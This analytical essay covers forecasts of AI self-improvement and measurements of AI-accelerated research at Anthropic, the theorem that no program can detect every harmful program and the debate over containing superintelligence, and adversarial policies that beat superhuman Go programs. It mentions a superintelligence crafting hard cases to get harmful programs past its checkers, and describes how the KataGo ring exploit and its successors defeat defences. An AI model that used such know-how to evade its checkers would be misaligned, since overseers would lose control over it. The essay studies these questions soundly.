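The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out step by step in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He writes "AI" for a machine of human-level intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

- There will be AI within centuries.
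- If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing such as a war or a ban stops capable systems from using their abilities. This auxiliary assumption is fairly harmless, because people could check whether a war or ban had happened.

Chalmers gets from AI to AI+ by assuming that people will build AI by a method they can extend, for example by adding computing power. He gets from AI+ to AI++ by relying on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% better than its designers could then design one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. He cites Alan Turing as support, because Turing's abilities were not so far above the average person's,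 yet he designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Turing is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He grants that the proportionality thesis held then, but an intelligence explosion requires the thesis to hold through many rounds of self-improvement, and one early observation can't establish that. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example doesn't show a link between intelligence and design ability.

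### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that machine intelligence could grow fast enough for long enough after reaching human level to produce an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't dispute that machines could reach that level. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

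Such curves have misled people before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one to the world's population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve had fitted the past well, but growth slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set further limits. Finally, he cites a survey in which exponential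 growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks.

The objection about linear gains depends on the units. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, but they still allow superintelligence if they lie far above the human level. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. Thorstad argues against growth by several orders of magnitude, but a machine could be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense after much less growth.

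A more serious objection is that ideas get harder to find. But if AI does the research, better AI also increases the research effort. Progress speeds up only if that effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

### One number that decides

A simple model shows what to measure. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that

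A = Rʳ

where r is the return to research. Suppose also that AI does all the research and that its speed is proportional to A.

To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Each doubling also doubles the speed of research, so the next one takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
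|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years |

Good's intelligence explosion requires r above 1. Small differences around that value matter, because ten doublings take four times as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.2.

Thorstad's example of computer chips shows why falling research productivity does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the research needed to maintain that pace grew eighteenfold. Transistor counts therefore doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which makes r about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if each doubling of transistors had also doubled the speed of research. Better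 chips did not do the research, however, and making them required increasingly expensive factories.

The model leaves out things like factories. AI researchers need computing power to run experiments and train new models, and they also need data and, so far, human colleagues. If any of these is scarce, doubling A will not double the speed of research.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put some of these things back in. They avoid the popular term "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a note in which two of the paper's authors explain why. Some people, Musk among them, use the term when AI contributes anything to its own improvement, and others reserve it for research with no human involvement, so two people can disagree about whether it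 has begun while agreeing on every fact. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress would keep speeding up even if the human staff, the computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Their condition is

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to software > 1

As before, r is the return to research. By one estimate, software efficiency has tripled each year, and the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled, so r is about 1.

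The forecast measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Based on how scores have risen with computing power, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of efficiency must also roughly double research effort, which will happen if each point adds about 15% to research productivity.

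To estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity, the researchers compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the engineers were probably exaggerating, which would make the true gain smaller. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not strong enough now for self-sustaining acceleration, but that it is getting stronger.

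This conclusion is fragile. The METR note also lists an estimate that overall AI training efficiency improves tenfold a year. Substituting only that figure raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be self-sustaining. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points is just over 4% a point. The note describes its calibration as "very loose". According to the note, the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and a long and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

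### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Better estimates require data that only AI companies have. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the figure needs an outside check, for example by people who rate a sample of tasks without knowing which month each comes from. The share of work Claude leads also doesn't measure its share of the progress. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would finish only 1.35 times as quickly.

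Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have made a researcher at Anthropic more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. By the middle of the year, human review of the code had become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported that agents at the company spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. This is Thorstad's bottleneck in practice, though the same agents could do up to five times as much if Anthropic eliminated the waiting.

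Surveys of staff are poor evidence of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the size of its survey and the wording of the questions. METR had reason to be wary, because in its own 2025 trial experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. By October 2026, Anthropic staff answering informal polls estimated a gain of about twelvefold with the newest internal model, and METR gave these answers very little weight.

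A controlled test gave more modest results. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Through 82 improvements, they had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. It then let six AI models continue from a highly optimised version, each with up to $10,000 to spend, enough for about a 4% improvement at the human rate. They made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. The harvest jumps when the robot first arrives, but the size of that jump doesn't show how much the robot will pick once the low branches are bare.

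The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They interviewed researchers and saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released. They concluded that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

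Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card, and raised this to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known forecaster, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. An estimate of 1.9 is therefore stronger evidence than it would be if everyone had predicted a doubling.

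El Louadi saw no bend in the trend in data up to the third quarter of 2025 and counted this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. METR dates the bend to about October 2025. By El Louadi's reasoning, the bend should now count somewhat in favour of an explosion.

The 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it would be between 1.1 and 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and 1.4 if METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR also warns, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The calculation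 also treats every point on the index as an equal amount of progress, which is a convention.

### Is AI the cause?

A faster pace supports Good's theory only if AI caused it. When Anthropic's scores jumped in spring 2026, Todd listed several other explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* A single good model might be a fluke. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at that rate. At the time, Todd did not think AI-assisted research was the reason.

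METR had more evidence, since several later models stayed on the steeper line. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

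Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that AI is speeding up its research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying the details would show competitors how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement without seeing that evidence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but depends on the company for access, which critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) consider a weakness in a watchdog.

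The disagreement matters because Anthropic has promised stricter security once progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. The company said in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reading is reasonable if the years before October 2025 are a fair baseline, but METR suspects they may have been unusually slow, in which case the current pace is less than twice the fastest earlier one.

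### Why a fast start does not fix the end

A doubled pace does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because better tools could double the pace once, after which progress would continue steadily at the new speed. METR measured how quickly the models improved while the company was also adding staff and computing power.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the distinction with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. If each improvement in AI leads to 0.6 of an equal improvement in the next development cycle, the effects die away, and the total gain is 2.5 times the original. If it leads to 1.2, the effects grow with each cycle. Progress can be fast with a number below 1 if people and money are driving it, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. Researchers therefore have to measure the feedback as well as the pace of progress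 to find out whether the number is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could publish how much of their research budget goes to running AI models, a figure nobody outside the companies knows. The companies could also give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

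Even a perfect measurement would describe the loop only at today's level of AI, and the loop's strength can change. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and that AI can improve only one of them. At first, each improvement saves a noticeable amount and helps produce the next. But as the cost of the improved process approaches zero, training becomes at most twice as efficient, and the loop stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The loop could also stop because a process reaches its natural limit, or because better algorithms turn out to need larger training runs than anyone can afford. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the conclusion.

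A loop could also run for a long time without leading to superintelligence. AI systems can improve quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and making training more efficient is one of them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think faster progress in such narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than faster progress in all abilities. The result might be AI systems that are superhuman at programming and mathematics but still poor at running a company or judging a research direction. A benchmark index made up of easily checked tasks would not distinguish this narrow progress from general progress.

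Cotra's "naive extrapolation" assumes that the acceleration compounds, and it leads to superintelligence within a year, so it is unusually easy to test. If Anthropic's models are improving no faster in November 2027 than they were in October 2026, the acceleration will not have compounded as the extrapolation assumes. If the pace has doubled again, anyone who expected a brief spurt will have to explain why it has lasted. Another doubling would not refute Thorstad's main objection, which concerns growth over many orders of magnitude, but it would leave people less time to find out whether he was right.

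## The theorem that no program can detect every harmful program

New measurements can overturn a forecast but not a mathematical proof. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running it would harm people. They conclude that "total containment is, in principle, impossible". The Max Planck Society's press release made a stronger claim in its headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

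The theorem is correct, and no experiment could overturn it. The headline doesn't follow from it.

### Programs that never stop

Some programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, while one that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 never does. These cases are obvious from the program's text, but others are not. For example, a short program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture either, so we don't know whether the program halts.

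The halting problem is to find a single procedure that can determine, in finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Running the program is not enough. If it halts, we will eventually see it halt, but if it is still running after a thousand years, it might still halt the next day.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such procedure. Suppose somebody claims to have one, called Halts. We can use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program and does two things:

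1. It uses Halts to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever. If the answer is no, it stops.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will halt, and halts if Halts predicts that it will loop. Halts is wrong either way, so it doesn't work as claimed. The same argument applies to any candidate, however clever its author or fast its computer.

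### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the detection of harm, which means showing that anyone who could solve the second could solve the first. They suppose that someone has a perfect harm detector. For any program T and input I, they then describe a program called HaltHarm:

1. Run T on I, with no effect on the outside world.
2. Harm people.

HaltHarm reaches its second step only if T halts on I. A perfect detector would classify HaltHarm as harmful if T halts, and as harmless if T runs forever. We could then find out whether T halts by applying the detector to HaltHarm, without running HaltHarm. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect detector. For example, if T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the detector would have to settle the conjecture.

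So every detector fails on at least one combination of program and input, either by giving the wrong answer or by never giving one. Different detectors may fail on different programs, but no program can defeat every detector. If one detector calls everything harmful and another calls everything harmless, one of them is right about any given program. The difficulty is being right about all programs with the same procedure.

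Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that safety is harder to confirm than harm. If harm means performing a specified forbidden operation, anyone who runs a harmful program for long enough will see it happen. But no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program without also passing some harmful ones. To prove this for a given certifier, he constructs a program that searches for its own safety certificate and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A certifier that never passes a harmful program can't issue this certificate, so the program searches forever and is safe, but the certifier never confirms it.

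### A program that is easy to prove safe

Proving that one particular program is safe may still be easy. Suppose a program controls an insulin pump, and that another program, which may be as complicated as you like, recommends an hourly dose *r*. The pump program follows three rules:

- If *r* is below 0, deliver nothing.
- If *r* is between 0 and 10 units, deliver *r*.
- If *r* is above 10 units, deliver 10.

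The pump never delivers more than 10 units an hour, because every number falls under one of the three rules and none of them allows a larger dose. This short proof covers infinitely many inputs, and we didn't need to know how the other program arrives at its recommendation.

The proof assumes that the pump works as described and that overdoses are the only danger. If the recommending program runs forever, the pump receives no number and delivers nothing, which stays within the limit but could kill the patient. An engineer could fix this by adding a time limit and a default dose. A doctor would have to judge whether 10 units is a safe maximum for this patient.

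The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gave an even simpler example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, though people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Programmers also have tools that prove that moderately large programs, including Windows device drivers, halt. When such a tool can't find a proof either way, it returns "unknown", which Turing's theorem permits.

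A gatekeeper could use the same method and refuse any program it can't prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues would not count this as containment, because they require a strategy that blocks a machine's actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A gatekeeper that refuses everything lets no harm through, but it fails their definition because it also blocks harmless programs. The theorem rules out a gatekeeper that is always right, but not one whose only mistakes are unnecessary refusals.

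Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues come close to admitting this in their 2021 paper. In the abstract of a 2016 preprint with the same title, they had called "such containment" impossible. In 2021 they changed the phrase to "total containment" and added that, in the best case, people will have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That conclusion is much weaker than the title, and the errors could all be false alarms.

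### Why the proof says nothing special about superintelligence

No step from T to HaltHarm refers to how intelligent a program is, so the theorem applies equally to programs people wrote in the 1950s, if we ignore limits on memory. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result. Rice's theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the letter X. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has that property. CSER traces the core of the argument about harm to Rice.

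The theorem applies to smartphone apps as well as to a superintelligence, so it doesn't show that nobody could control a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without disaster. They say it is not obvious that we could be as confident about a superintelligence. That worry is sensible, but it comes from their expectations of what a superintelligence would be like, not from computability theory.

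They also use Rice's theorem to argue that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. But the same theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly, and people can still recognise a working pocket calculator. When Musk and LeCun disagreed about whether superintelligence had arrived, the problem was that they had not agreed on what would count as superintelligence.

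Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program, can receive any possible program as input, and can perform at least one operation that harms people. Their conclusion about superintelligence is only as well supported as this assumption.

CSER replies that we are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. This reply is incomplete, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and no procedure can predict what it will do for every T and I. If a superintelligence's harmful actions likewise depended on the outcome of an arbitrary computation, no procedure could predict its behaviour in every case.

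However, a machine is not unpredictable in this way just because it can run any program. An insulin pump limited to 10 units an hour never delivers more than that, even if a computer that can run any program recommends the dose. Turing observed that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and an eraser can also carry out any program, and CSER points out that we would hardly call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

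CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems such as epidemics and climate change, because it would need a general programming language and information about the whole world. Using a general language is harmless in itself, since the program that prints "I am not dangerous" can be written in one. The claim that a superintelligence would need information about the whole world is a guess. CSER is also guessing when it says that an AI could surpass people at all their usual tasks without running arbitrary programs. Existing AI agents write and run code because it is useful, so a ban would probably make a superintelligence less useful, but nobody has measured by how much.

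### Machines built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose that developers build only systems that are certain to halt. Many neural networks already meet this condition, because they perform a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations on each input. If the input has a fixed length of *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. In principle, developers could run the network on all of them and check each output with a "judge function", a program that decides whether the output is acceptable.

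In practice they could not, because a prompt of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a more general form of the insulin pump's limit, which checks only the outputs the network actually produces and replaces any that the judge function rejects with a harmless substitute.

Loops can undo the guarantee that a system will stop. A language model generates one fragment of text at a time until it produces a marker that ends the answer. It might never produce that marker, so developers stop it after a maximum number of fragments. But an agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever, even though each call ends. A counter that shuts down the whole system after a set number of steps solves this. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a goal that increasingly penalizes running for longer. This safeguard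 is weaker because it works only if the system really pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which is part of what they are trying to verify.

A system that always halts can still be dangerous, since it might send one lethal command and stop. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it possible in principle to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make the system aligned. Their filter is no more reliable than its judge function, and they call defining that function the main practical difficulty. The judge function for the pump only has to compare a number with 10, but one for advice on running an economy would have to predict the effects of the advice.

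In principle, the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. A closed machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and once it repeats one, it loops forever. But even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Time limits have a similar drawback. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can always decide whether a program will do something forbidden within a given number of steps, but for some programs an infallible checker takes about as long as running them.

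Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues have solved the problem for only one machine at a time. One finite design can be checked, but a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 rules out a general method for confirming that a property holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita thinks an AI that rewrites itself needs this broader guarantee because nobody knows which design it will adopt next. But the theorem does not rule out requiring a new proof before each change, though the AI would then lose some harmless improvements and might improve much more slowly.

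"Busy beavers" show how much people can find out about a restricted class of programs. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before halting. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used these machines to illustrate how hard containment would be, noting that about 40 machines with five states were believed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration determined which of the trillions of five-state machines halt, with a computer-checked proof. No single method can do this for every number of states.

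### Where observation comes back in

Alfonseca told the journalist Yuan (2021) that if human-level AI never arrives, the theorem will be "just a theoretical exercise". The theorem would still be true and apply to ordinary software. But he is right that a proof can't establish whether any real system satisfies the theorem's definitions. That requires examining how the system was built, what it can run, and what its outputs can affect.

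They also have to find out how often the hard cases occur. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, a short trial run usually gave the right answer. Most of the programs that caused trouble were ones he had constructed to defeat the checker. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary software, although programmers don't write code at random. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence trying to get a harmful program past its checkers, since it might write hard cases on purpose.

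A gatekeeper that admits only programs with a valid proof of safety would reject those cases too, but it might reject so much useful work that people would stop using it. Researchers can begin to measure this loss by asking today's coding agents for programs with safety proofs and counting how many harmless programs the gatekeeper rejects.

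## Chess, Go and uncapped exams: measuring performance above the human level

Anyone can download a chess program that plays better than the world champion, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to examine. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and within about ten years the best humans had no realistic chance against the best programs. These programs are superhuman only at chess, but people can play them safely and as often as they like to find out which claims about a superior player they can test.

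### A scale that works above the human level

Chess players measure strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed around 1960. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If a player's rating is D points lower than the opponent's, the system predicts that the player will score, on average,

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points a game. Equal players should score 0.5 each. The best programs are roughly 750 points ahead of the best humans, so a champion should score about 0.013 points a game, or one point in 76 games. This prediction is falsifiable. If the champion scored 10 points in 100 games, the true gap would probably be closer to 380 points.

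The Elo rating system needs only the results of games, so it works for programs as well as people, even when nobody understands how the winner played. It also has the equal steps that intelligence in general lacks, because a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale.

Programmers learn little by testing a new program against people, because all good programs win almost every game. Instead, they test it against other programs and connect its rating to human ratings through a chain of opponents. If A's odds of beating B are ten to one, and B's odds of beating C are the same, the rating formula puts A's odds of beating C at a hundred to one. This calculation relies on the auxiliary assumption that a single number describes a player's strength against every opponent, and that assumption has failed badly in Go.

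### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Most of us can't do that, but we can still predict that Deep Blue would beat us. Yudkowsky calls this "Vingean uncertainty", after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he could not write realistically about characters much more intelligent than himself.

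We can make this prediction because chess has a clear rule for winning. Even a beginner can recognise checkmate without understanding how the program achieved it. We also know that the program is designed to win, and we have seen it do so many times. Running a national economy has no equivalent of checkmate. To predict that a superintelligence would do it well, we would first have to agree on what "well" means, and people disagree about how much unemployment to accept for how much growth.

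Yudkowsky and Soares's premise that a superintelligence would defeat humanity is also a prediction about who would win, not how. It would be fairly clear which side had won, but unlike chess players, the two sides would not start equal. A decent club player should beat a chess program that starts without its queen and both rooks. Chess players can test how large a handicap a stronger player can overcome. Nobody has run an equivalent test with a machine that is more intelligent than people but starts without factories, soldiers or hands.

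### Catching a stronger player in a contradiction

The result of a game doesn't show which moves were mistakes. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) look for a superhuman system's errors without a better system to consult, by asking it related questions and comparing the answers. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. We don't need to be football experts to see that at least one of these numbers is wrong, though we can't tell which.

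They tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that evaluates each position on a scale from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. Leela's evaluation should stay the same in four situations:

- A player makes the only legal move.
- A player makes the move that Leela recommends.
- White and Black swap positions.
- Someone rotates or reflects a board that has no pawns and no possibility of castling.

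Fluri and colleagues used 400,000 positions from a database of games for each of the first three rules and generated 200,000 for the last. Leela was usually consistent. Its evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of the rotated or reflected positions, 0.2% of the recommended moves, 0.05% of the forced moves and 0.01% of the swapped positions. But a few errors were very large. In one position from a master's game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance, because White could force mate.

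More computation helped only gradually. When Leela searched eight times as much before answering, contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. But a wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a bad move, because if Leela overrates all its options equally, it will still choose the best one.

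Few systems outside games were superhuman in 2023, so Fluri and colleagues also used questions that, for other reasons, nobody could mark. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events that had not happened yet, using 380 questions in 1,220 versions. They rated the size of each contradiction from 0 to 1, and the table shows how often the rating was above 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
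| The chances that something will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction (sprint records never get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The probabilities of two events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Legal decisions are hard to mark because judges disagree about them. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a smaller model that looks for human rights violations in court cases. When they reworded the fact this model weighted most heavily, it reversed half of its findings of no violation.

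A consistency check can prove that there is an error, but not that the answers are true. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question about probabilities obeys the first, second and fourth rules in the table perfectly without knowing anything. A careful liar can also be consistent, and developers might train a model to pass the checks they know about without making it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large contradictions caused by rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

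The method also has trouble with forecasts that influence what they predict. If customers hear a trusted model forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. If they hear that it will survive, they may leave their money in, and it may survive. Either forecast could be correct if it were the only one the customers heard.

### How an amateur beat a superhuman program

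Even a very rare weakness can lose games if an opponent knows how to find it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for one in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete to control more of the board.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, entirely against a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it look up the moves KataGo was likely to make. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. These wins were close to a technicality. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained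 a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

The new adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo doesn't seem to detect the danger until it is too late. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it uses 4,096 steps of search per move, but the adversary won 95.7% of games at that setting. At ten million steps per move, the adversary still won 72%. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

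The adversary wins 95.7% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman program, but it is bad at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. Under Elo's formula, that win rate would put the adversary about 540 points above KataGo. The amateurs who beat the adversary would have to be rated higher still, although KataGo would easily beat them in an ordinary game. A system that gives each player a single rating, as Elo's does, can't account for all three results.

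The same strategy worked against other superhuman Go programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, used it without computer help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

Human champions might have blind spots too, but nobody can make a fixed copy of a champion and play against it until something works, so comparing them with KataGo may seem unfair. Still, a person who had lost a ring of stones this way would soon learn to protect the next one, and KataGo did not learn this as easily.

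KataGo's developer had started some of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The practice protected KataGo against the original adversary, but not against new ones. One new adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 steps of search, using a different kind of trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. Another, which used a larger ring, won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 steps.

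For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary and a defender against each other in alternating turns for nine rounds. The final defender easily beat the earlier adversaries. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, and it won 81% of games at 512 steps. Finally, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, which was also vulnerable to the ring strategy. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet an opponent that tries this strategy.

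KataGo's wins over strong players were good evidence that it could beat them. They were not a severe test, in Mayo's sense, of whether it had a major weakness, because opponents who played normally were unlikely to find one. The prediction that KataGo would win was also reliable only against such opponents.

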